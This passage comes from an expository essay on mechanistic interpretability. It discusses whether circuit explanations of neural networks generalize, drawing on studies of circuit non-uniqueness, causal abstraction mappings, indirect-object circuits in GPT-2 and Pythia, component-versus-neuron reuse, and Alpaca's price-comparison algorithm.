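We can make a claim coarser by asserting less about the same cases, which makes it safer, or by asserting the same thing about more cases, which makes it riskier. If we start with "all jadeite is green", replacing "green" with "coloured" does the first, and replacing "jadeite" with "jade" does the second. We therefore need to check which kind of change a coarser claim involves. If it involves both, as "all jade is coloured" does, neither claim follows from the other and we can't rank them by logic alone. A network study that moves from "these heads in this model sort the list" to "language models sort lists"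 likewise drops some detail and covers far more cases.

Where a coarse claim is simply weaker, it is no achievement for it to survive more often. An invented example shows why, and also why the weaker claim may still be the right one to use. A town has 200 electronic door locks, each with a four-digit code. An inspector considers three claims, each of which includes the one before:

| Claim | True of | Will the right code open the door? | How many tries might a thief need? | Which chip does the checking? |
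|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lock opens for the right code and no other | 198 of 200 | Yes | Up to 10,000 | No answer |
| It does so by checking the digits from left to right and stopping at the first wrong one | 118 of 200 | Yes | Up to 40 | No answer |
| The chip nearest the keypad does this checking | 70 of 200 | Yes | Up to 40 | The one nearest the keypad |

The figures in the second column could not have risen from one row to the next, whatever the locks were like, so their order gives no information about the locks. The size of each drop reflects how much the locks differ inside.

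A resident wants to know only whether the right code will open the door. The first claim is best for this purpose because it is true of nearly every lock, and if the code is right, it makes no difference how the lock checks it.

An insurer who wants to know how long the door would withstand a thief needs the second claim. A lock that stops at the first wrong digit takes slightly longer to reject a code that starts correctly. A thief with a good timer can try all ten first digits, keep the one with the slowest rejection and move on to the next digit, finding the code in at most 4 × 10 = 40 tries. The method of checking therefore greatly affects how long the lock holds out, even though it doesn't affect whether the right code works. Someone who has to replace a faulty chip needs the third claim, although it is true of barely a third of the locks.

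The insurer still wants something more reliable than 118 out of 200. Suppose one manufacturer made 120 of the locks, including all 118 that stop at the first wrong digit. "This manufacturer's locks check from left to right and stop at the first wrong digit" is true of 118 of its 120 locks. This claim is as detailed as the second and almost as reliable as the first, but the insurer has to know who made the lock to use it.

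## If several explanations fit the same network, which one can be carried over?

A researcher who has patched a network knows only that one explanation passed the tests, and others might have passed them too. Explanations whose predictions match on every test so far can still predict different results in the next case, so whether a claim carries over depends partly on which rival explanations the tests have ruled out.

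*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a very small network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X. The network outputs 1 if at least one of them holds 1, so its output always equals X. An experimenter tests a possible circuit by setting every node outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. A alone, B alone, and A with B all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't narrow these to one, because A alone and B alone are equally small.

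Suppose further training damages A so that it always holds 0. The network's output stays the same, as it would if the circuit were B alone. If the circuit were A alone, the output would always be 0. But if the damage leaves A stuck at 1, the network always outputs 1, and "B alone" gives the wrong prediction. Only the circuit with both nodes gives the right prediction in both cases. The experimenter could have discovered earlier that both nodes matter by setting one node at a time in the intact network. In a large network, however, a second route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody yet knows how to choose interventions that would expose every such route.

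### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In one search, they started with location. They looked for circuits that reproduce the output, then for a logical operation that each neuron in the circuit could be performing. In the other, they started with an algorithm for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps under interchange interventions.

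The first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second search covered only two algorithms and found mappings with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy of 1 for both. There were 159 such mappings in total, excluding special cases of other mappings.

A second XOR network shows where some of these interpretations come from. One neuron in its first hidden layer is least active when both inputs are 1 and most active when both are 0. To read it as a logical operation, we have to divide its range of activity into "yes" and "no". The neuron means "the inputs are not both 1" if we divide the range at a low point, and "neither input is 1" if we divide it higher up. Another neuron in the layer can be read in the same two ways. One circuit has 24 consistent interpretations, and the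 meanings of these two neurons in 12 of them are swapped in the other 12.

Here the coarser description created the ambiguity. The neuron's activity differs between inputs with no 1s, one 1 and two 1s. Reducing these to a "yes" and a "no" means grouping the middle case with one of the other two, and either grouping is possible. The finer claim, that the activity falls as the number of 1s rises, doesn't require that choice.

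When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But networks that computed several logical functions at once had fewer explanations for each function, though the decline was no longer clear beyond four functions.

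XOR has only four possible inputs, so a network can get them all right in many ways. A language model has far more parts than the toy networks but also uses them for far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results whether more or fewer explanations would fit it. There is some evidence from larger models in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which proves that circuits with few parts in common can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some very different ones add up to nearly the same final activity. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference in activity doesn't change the answer.

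*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that in pre-trained language models from three families, alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. The argument above might suggest the opposite, since a confident model's wider margin tolerates larger differences. The two don't strictly conflict, because the study tested every subset of a particular group of neurons, whereas the proof concerns circuits drawn from a whole model. But the proof can't be used to predict how often researchers will find alternatives in practice.

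Some differences between explanations may be harmless. Makou and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models from EleutherAI, and found circuits that differed in structure but not in function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices of analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

### Any algorithm, any network

We could give up on finding the one right circuit and claim only that the network follows a certain algorithm. But the XOR network already fitted two algorithms perfectly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much stronger result. If we allow any mapping at all, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, given five conditions:

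- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second, for example, almost certainly holds for an untrained transformer if we ignore rounding.

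The theorem is possible because the mapping itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. One example is the earlier hierarchical equality network that computes its answer, Y, directly and keeps an unused record, S, of whether a=b. Nothing in it stores T, the algorithm's other variable (whether c=d). But as Geiger and colleagues point out, a mapping can define T as "S and Y agree". This gives the right value on every ordinary run, because the correct answer is true exactly when S and T agree.

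Repeating the swap of circles and squares changes S to false while T stays false, so the algorithm predicts "true". Under the mapping, T can stay false only if S and Y disagree. Since S is now false, the mapping has to set the network's stored answer to "true". The network then outputs "true", as predicted, although the comparison of S with T took place only in the mapping.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings from data. They compared mappings to whole neurons, linear mappings that rotate a layer's coordinates, and non-linear mappings computed by an auxiliary network. On the hierarchical equality task, linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network holds the two comparisons. Non-linear mappings scored almost perfectly in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. The most complex mappings even scored above 80%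 on a network with random weights.

The experiments on indirect object identification used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, although an untrained model can't do the task. The theorem applies only to networks that perform the task, so the problem also occurs in networks the theorem doesn't cover.

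For one algorithm, which copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists. Sutter and colleagues think their auxiliary network was too small to find it.

### Which mappings should count?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. A sufficiently complex non-linear mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, whereas the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This makes linear mappings seem like the better measure, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify that impression.

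A linear search will also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store information this way, but they knew of no such causal variable in a large pre-trained language model. A linear search can also make false discoveries. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear mappings combined causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researchers were looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible mapping.

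We can also require a mapping to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. The perfect mapping in the theorem is an extreme case of overfitting and may not be learnable from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues learned a mapping for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. But the mappings in their main experiments did well on held-out examples of the same kind, so new examples alone are not a strict enough test. A better test changes something the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names.

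Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted mapping. If every mapping is permitted, nearly every network implements nearly every algorithm. They accept this result because each mapping would, at least in principle, let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation also helps us predict new cases, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do that. The variable T above is an extreme case, since it can't help anyone predict the answer when the mapping needs the answer to compute T.

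If they are right, we can't first establish which explanation is correct and then ask whether it carries over, because carrying over is part of what makes it a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more realist view. They hold that a network's own computations contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers try to extract, and that a faithful explanation must match the network's activity layer by layer as well as its outputs. This is a reason to reject T, which the network never computes. But comparing an explanation's steps with a layer's activity also requires a mapping, unless we state the explanation in terms of the activity itself, which makes it hardly coarser than the network.

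### Comparing two networks without interpreting either

To carry a finding from one network to another, it might be enough to know that both follow the same algorithm, even if we can't say what it is. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure for estimating this, Congruity, compares networks without writing down an algorithm for either:

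1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that lie outside its circuit for the task. These parts shouldn't affect the behaviour, so each variant should still follow the original algorithm.
2. Check whether the first network's internal activity is at least as close to that of its own variant as to that of the second network. If so, add a point. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activity of each into that of the other.
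3. Do the same for the second network, comparing it with its own variant and with the first network.
4. Repeat all this for n rounds and add up the points, s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both networks follow the same algorithm, a network's own variant has no advantage, so each round should yield about one point out of two. For example, a hypothetical 54 points in 50 rounds would give 1 − |1.08 − 1| = 0.92. If the algorithms differ, a network's own variant should almost always be closer. A hypothetical 96 points in 50 rounds would then give 1 − |1.92 − 1| = 0.08.

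Sun and Toneva first tried this on their sorting and counting transformers. Models built from the same procedure scored high even though their architectures and weights differed, so those differences alone don't explain the lower scores between models built from different procedures.

Sun and Toneva then turned to indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared activity on 200 sentences. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the mixed pairs (Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small) scored higher than the rest. The researchers aren't sure why.

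The procedure can also compare two tasks within one model. GPT-2's activity when naming parts of speech was more like its activity when predicting closing brackets or end-of-sentence punctuation than its activity when predicting words in general. Predicting articles and prepositions did not show this closer resemblance. This fits the idea that the model predicts closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation mainly by syntax.

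The results on real models are encouraging, but they depend on earlier interpretation. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts lay outside the circuit, and they took this from the same studies whose grouping they were trying to reproduce. If several circuits fit a model, a part that lies outside one may belong to another. Models in one family also share a design and training data, which might make their activity similar even where their algorithms differ. And a high score only gives us reason to expect that the right explanation of the first network will also fit the second. It doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

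### What the evidence can settle

Other sciences also have to work with evidence that fits several explanations. Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to borrow four ideas from causal inference. The table applies them to the network with two copies of its input.

| Idea | Meaning | In the network with nodes A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity that would answer the question | The change in output when an experimenter sets A to 0 and leaves B alone |
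| Intervention class | The kinds of change that the question is about | Setting single nodes to 0 or 1 |
| Equivalence class | The explanations that the evidence can't tell apart | After tests of whole circuits: A alone, B alone, or A with B. After tests of single nodes: only A with B |
| Transportability | Whether a result from one setting holds in another, and under what conditions | The result still holds after further training if A and B still copy X and the output rule is unchanged |

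A circuit search shows that at least one adequate circuit exists. To call it "the" circuit, a researcher would also have to rule out other adequate circuits, or show that they differ only in ways that don't matter. Which differences matter depends on how the explanation will be used. Joshi and colleagues argue that someone who wants to sort inputs into two classes can tolerate more ambiguity about a model's representations than someone who wants to edit a single piece of knowledge. They also argue, against researchers who judge interpretability only by practical results, that success on one task is informative about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would fail on them.

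We don't always need a unique explanation, because we can carry over any conclusion that every remaining explanation supports. In the small example, before anyone tests single nodes, all three circuits imply that the intact network will output X, so we can carry over that prediction. They imply different results when A fails, so we can't yet carry over any prediction about damage. A coarse claim is useful here if it states what the rival explanations have in common, but not if it merely picks one of them, as "this neuron means 'neither input is 1'" does.

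Joshi and colleagues' pilot survey of 186 claims shows in more detail how researchers' wording goes beyond what their methods support. It grades methods and claims on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest rung covers associations, the middle rung covers the effects of interventions, and the highest covers what would have happened in a particular case under a different intervention. The survey also places claims of necessity and uniqueness on the highest rung. Activation patching is on the middle rung, so researchers who patch some attention heads and claim to have found "the circuit" are making a claim one rung above their evidence.

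Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their method allowed (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these were one rung too high. Another 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, typically because a classifier could read some information from a model's activity and the paper reported that the model "encodes" it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overstated claims, at 64%.

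These figures are less reliable than they look. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main grading under human supervision, and the choice of papers didn't follow a formal sampling plan. Seven language models then regraded all the claims from the same instructions. Their agreement on how strongly the claims were worded was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims graded as overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% across the models.

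The graders also counted "may encode" the same as "encodes", and they treated "the circuit" as a claim of uniqueness even if the paper said elsewhere that other circuits might exist. Excluding cases that depended only on such conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47.0%. Because the graders disagreed this much, the survey is better evidence that overstated wording is common than that it affects half of all claims.

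## When the inputs change, do the same parts do the work?

Even within a single network, whether the same parts matter on different inputs depends on the size of the parts. Large parts such as MLP blocks matter on almost every example of a task, but they also matter for almost every other task. Single neurons are more specific to a task, but few of them matter on most of its examples.

### The indirect-object circuit on altered prompts

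The best-known circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced by hand and published in 2023. On their account, the heads carry out indirect object identification in three steps. They find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the remaining name. In the earlier example, where Paul passes the salt, this leaves Anna.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) altered the prompts so that these steps should fail. In "After Anna and Paul sat down, Anna was hungry. Paul passed the salt to", both names occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves none. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name on about 89% of such prompts. When the circuit was run on its own, its raw score for the right name was 2.72 higher than for the wrong one,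 compared with a gap of 2.12 for the full model. When the prompt mentioned Anna a third time, the gap was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model.

The circuit did better because of how it was tested. To run a circuit on its own, experimenters replace the signals on every path outside it with averages. In the original prompts only Paul is repeated, so the circuit includes paths from the second "Paul" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such paths from a second "Anna". On its own, the circuit therefore can't detect that Anna is repeated too, and it always suppresses Paul. In the full model, one of the heads that pass on the repetition signal splits its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

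Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 original connections, plus 10 more connections for each extra mention of Anna. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the full model's preference. In this case the list of heads, a fairly detailed claim about location, carried over unchanged, while the more abstract three-step algorithm, as stated, predicted a failure that didn't happen. But the evidence comes from one small model and two prompt formats that differ from the original by a few words.

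A head can also perform the same function when its inputs change. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt, and the circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names. Many signals were common to both orders, but the head that copies the name to the output (layer 9, head 9) received markedly different signals in the two groups. The claim that this head copies the name is true for both orders, but a claim about the signal that determines which name it copies has to specify the order.

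A circuit sometimes fails completely on a variant of its task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on 136 pairs of task variants, and in seven pairs neither variant's circuit worked on the other.

### What an average score can miss

Researchers usually score a circuit by its average performance over many prompts, so a circuit can score well even if other parts of the network take over on a few of them. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the original prompt and set the activity of the rest of the network to what the replacement prompt produced. They measured how far the circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's, with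 0 meaning identical.

For indirect object identification, the average distance was 5.15 and the largest was 14.64. Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some parts outside the circuit are inactive until a romantic object appears. Another GPT-2 small circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year, did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

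Some of the damage may come from the replacement prompts. For a third circuit, in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt. It contained a parameter called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" even though the original prompt didn't mention it. So parts outside the circuit can affect the answer, but they may not do so when the network processes an ordinary prompt.

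A more recent test uses the model's own mistakes instead of searching for unusual prompts. In one test set of 26,000 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 225, so a circuit that reproduced none of these mistakes could still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored right and wrong answers separately. Four circuits for the task, including the one traced by hand, matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its mistakes.

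The mistakes that the hand-traced circuit failed to reproduce depended largely on heads it left out. Zhang and colleagues restored the output of selected heads at selected words, making 63 additions in total. On new prompts, this raised the share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original list of heads therefore explains the model's right answers much better than its mistakes. But a circuit for the Python task reproduced slightly more of its model's mistakes (69.4%) than of its right answers (65.6%).

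### Heads and blocks compared with neurons

All these tests started from a circuit of a given grain, whereas Li and Subramani (2026) compared two grains directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, finding an object's colour in a passage, and an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice science questions.

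For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every part of the model by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this separately for components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and for single MLP neurons. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effects of activation patching from the network's gradients. This is much faster than patching each part in turn.

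Reuse measures how much of a typical example's circuit belongs to the task's circuit. If C is the circuit for one example and S is the task's circuit, then

reuse = average over examples of (number of parts in both S and C) / (number of parts in C).

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. Parts A, B and C each appear in at least half of them, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, and reuse is the average of these fractions, 67%.

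The specificity gap measures whether the task's circuit matters more to that task than other circuits do:

gap = (accuracy lost after ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost after ablating each other task's circuit).

If removing addition's own circuit lowers its score by 50 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 30 points. A gap of zero means that removing one of the other circuits hurts addition as much, on average, as removing its own.

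| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The coarse claim that certain components matter for addition will usually hold for the next addition problem, but it would be about as true of science questions. The finer claim that certain neurons matter is much more specific to addition, but most of the neurons that matter for one sum don't matter for most others. The few that do recur are still important. On average, ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons did, and the difference was about half the models' original accuracy.

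The result for components is largely due to the size of an MLP block. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components. For addition, almost all the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two choices of 24 blocks from 26 share at least 22, and removing 24 of the 26 would probably make the model do badly at everything. The circuit for addition is therefore nearly the full set of MLP blocks, which explains why it recurs and why it isn't specific to addition.

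RelP chose more heads, but ablating its component circuits did only slightly more harm than ablating random components. Its small specificity gap is weaker evidence that tasks share their important components, because there was little damage to compare.

Large parts aren't always general-purpose, though. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in every example's circuit. When they ablated those exclusive to addition, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. No other task had such a distinctive set of components.

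### Features and the indirect-object exception

Researchers look for sparse autoencoder features because neurons and heads mix several meanings. These features eased the trade-off only a little when Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma 2 2B, carrying over to new examples slightly better than neurons did. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% for components on every task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The specificity gap was about the same for features and neurons, at 28.3% and 29.7% of the model's original accuracy. Features did give a more compact description, with about 226 in a typical task's circuit against 2,242 neurons.

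Indirect object identification was an exception to the result for neurons. Ablating the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so those neurons were neither necessary nor specific. The experiment with features suggests why. At least half of the examples had 256 features in common, and ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own most important features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

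No fixed list of features can then explain how the model chooses the name. A coarser claim, such as "features that represent the candidate names determine the answer", might still hold for every prompt, but the experiment only tested lists of parts. It compares the sizes of parts and can't show whether a model follows the same steps when its important neurons change.

The choice of scoring method also affected which parts were selected. The two methods' scores for the same example were only weakly correlated (0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the parts found by either method were found by both. For neurons, the overlap was 0.16. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so its circuit for addition tends to overlap more with its circuit for another task than with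 RelP's circuit for addition.

The trade-off between reuse and specificity appears with both methods, and when ablation replaces activity with an average instead of zero, so it is better supported than any particular circuit. But the models had at most 4 billion parameters and each task required only a short answer, so the results might differ for larger models or longer tasks.

### Different connections for the same copying task

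Connections between components are a finer level of description than the components themselves. Makou and colleagues studied these connections with a task in which the words change but the required computation stays the same. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. It has to continue with the target, in effect by finding where the five words appeared before and copying what came next.

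They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a fifth condition that mixed words at roughly their natural frequencies. They then used a search method called ACDC, which tests a model's connections one at a time, discards those whose removal barely changes the output, and keeps the rest as a circuit. They ran the search three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

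Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model, and the circuits for rare words were larger in the four biggest models. Based on these differences, someone who compared only the lists of connections could have reported a special mechanism for rare words.

Makou and colleagues tested this by starting with the connections found in all five conditions and adding those found in only one. If the added connections were specialized for that condition, they should have helped much more there than in the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, which is 97% as much. In the other models, this percentage ranged from 81% to 96%. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions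 recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

Much of the variation came from the search itself. When they repeated the search on new examples from the same band, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits from different runs did about equally well on each other's test examples. If information can travel along several routes, removing any one of them changes little, and small differences in the examples can determine which one the search removes first. Language models therefore show the same non-uniqueness that exhaustive searches found in toy networks.

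*Certified Circuits* (2026) argues that if a circuit changes when its dataset changes, we can't expect it to transfer to new kinds of input. It therefore repeats the search on many random subsets of the data and keeps the parts whose selection is provably stable. The copying circuits changed with the dataset and still worked on other words, so a circuit can perform well on new inputs without being stable. But we do need stability to claim that particular connections carry the computation.

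### How a coarser test hid the alternatives

The gap of up to 85 percentage points between the two ways of scoring a circuit comes from this copying experiment. If a search selects three of a head's 100 outgoing connections, a test of single connections lets only those three carry their normal signals, while a test of whole sources lets all 100 do so. In the largest Pythia model, the connections common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy in the stricter, single-connection test and 97% in the looser, whole-source test.

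The looser test also hides the existence of other circuits. Suppose a second search selects three different connections from the same head. If the two circuits have the same sources overall, the looser test restores the same connections for both and gives them identical scores, so they look like one very accurate circuit. The stricter test shows that they are different circuits and that each may be incomplete.

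The coarser claim that these components, with all their connections, can do the task is legitimate, and the test of whole sources is the right way to check it. But the score from that test is not evidence for a particular list of connections.

### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. When the researchers ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can detect a clean split in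 a small network, though perhaps not a partial one in a pre-trained language model.

The transfer test could also miss small differences. Depending on the model, an advantage for a circuit's own band had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. These disappeared when the researchers set the removed connections to zero instead of filling them with activity from altered prompts, so they attribute the advantage to how they removed connections. They may be right, but setting the connections to zero also reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, which left little room for a difference to appear.

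In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common ones, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues think this is because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the other circuits. Because the search kept or dropped each connection for the whole prompt, it would have missed cases where two frequency bands use the same connection at different positions.

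A second experiment, on choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results. Connections specific to one band helped the other bands 94% to 99% as much as their own. In one of the five models, circuits still had a reliable 1.9-point advantage on their own band.

### One circuit for addition, or sixty-four?

All these comparisons need a cut-off to decide which parts belong to a circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) instead scores every connection by how much ablating it changes performance on average. Two subtasks use similar circuits if their scores rank the connections in a similar order. A model's circuit stability for a task is the average rank correlation between the scores for the task's subtasks.

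Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B on sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long, giving 8 × 8 = 64 subtasks. The number of addition circuits depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. A similarity threshold of 0.4 gives one circuit. A threshold of 0.6 gives about five, including one for numbers of equal length and others for sums where the first or the second number is longer. As the threshold approaches 1, every subtask gets its own circuit.

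The grouping at 0.6 did match a difference in behaviour. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, even though order doesn't affect the sum. The coarsest description, a single circuit for addition, would not have predicted this difference.

However, a change of circuit is not always a bad sign. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on Boolean expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets can't change the answer. Yet the model relied on different connections when there were brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40%. If an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so the model should treat the two forms differently. It again used different connections, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

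These are correlations from a few models and tasks, and a harder problem might both lower accuracy and change the ranking of connections. Sun also acknowledges that stability depends on how we draw the network as a graph. If the graph has a single connection from input to output, the circuit can never change because there is only one connection to rank. If the graph includes every machine operation, nobody knows how stable the circuit would be. The measure is also based on connections rather than algorithms, so a model that carries out the same procedure through different connections on two kinds of input counts as using two circuits.

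## When the inputs change, does the model still follow the same algorithm?

A change of circuit doesn't show that a model has changed its algorithm. To test the algorithm, researchers need a high-level causal model and a mapping that works on one set of inputs. They can then repeat the swaps on other inputs. In a number-comparison task, the algorithm held on every variation researchers tried. In a list-lookup task, the algorithm held for short lists but failed in the middle of long ones.

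### Comparing a price with two bounds

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, studied Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained further to follow instructions. They told it to say yes if an item's price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered about 85% of these questions correctly, but the researchers had left out very narrow and very wide price ranges, where it made more mistakes.

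They wrote down four algorithms that would always give the right answer:

- **Left boundary:** check whether the price is above the lower bound, and leave the rest of the computation unspecified.
- **Left and right boundary:** check the price against each bound separately, and say yes if it passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance:** find the midpoint of the range, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width.
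- **Bracket identity:** store the two bounds as a single interval, and check whether the price lies inside it.

These algorithms all give correct answers, but swapping intermediate values between runs can distinguish them. Suppose the base question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $8.00 is between $3.00 and $7.00. Both answers are "no". The base price fails the lower check and passes the upper one, while the source price does the reverse. If Alpaca runs separate checks, copying the result of the source's lower check into the base run should change the answer to "yes". If it stores an interval, copying the source's interval makes it compare $1.00 with $3.00 and $7.00, and the answer stays "no". Copying the source's midpoint, $5.00, also leaves the answer at "no", because $1.00 is $4.00 away and half the base interval's width is $2.00.

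To find where Alpaca might hold each variable, Wu and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It rotates the coordinates of a layer's activity and adjusts the rotation until swapping a block of the new coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. In the original method, a researcher chooses the size of the block, but their version, Boundless DAS, learns it along with the rotation. They ran it for each algorithm at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. Where it succeeded, a variable needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

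The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy for each algorithm. The last column gives the share of the distance from the random score to a perfect score that this accuracy covers.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 80% |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 72% |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 25% |
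| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 30% |

The two boundary algorithms scored about as high as they could, since Alpaca's own mistakes limit how often a swap can produce the right answer. They scored high in only a few places. Alpaca seemed to finish the checks around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and later copy the results to the final token.

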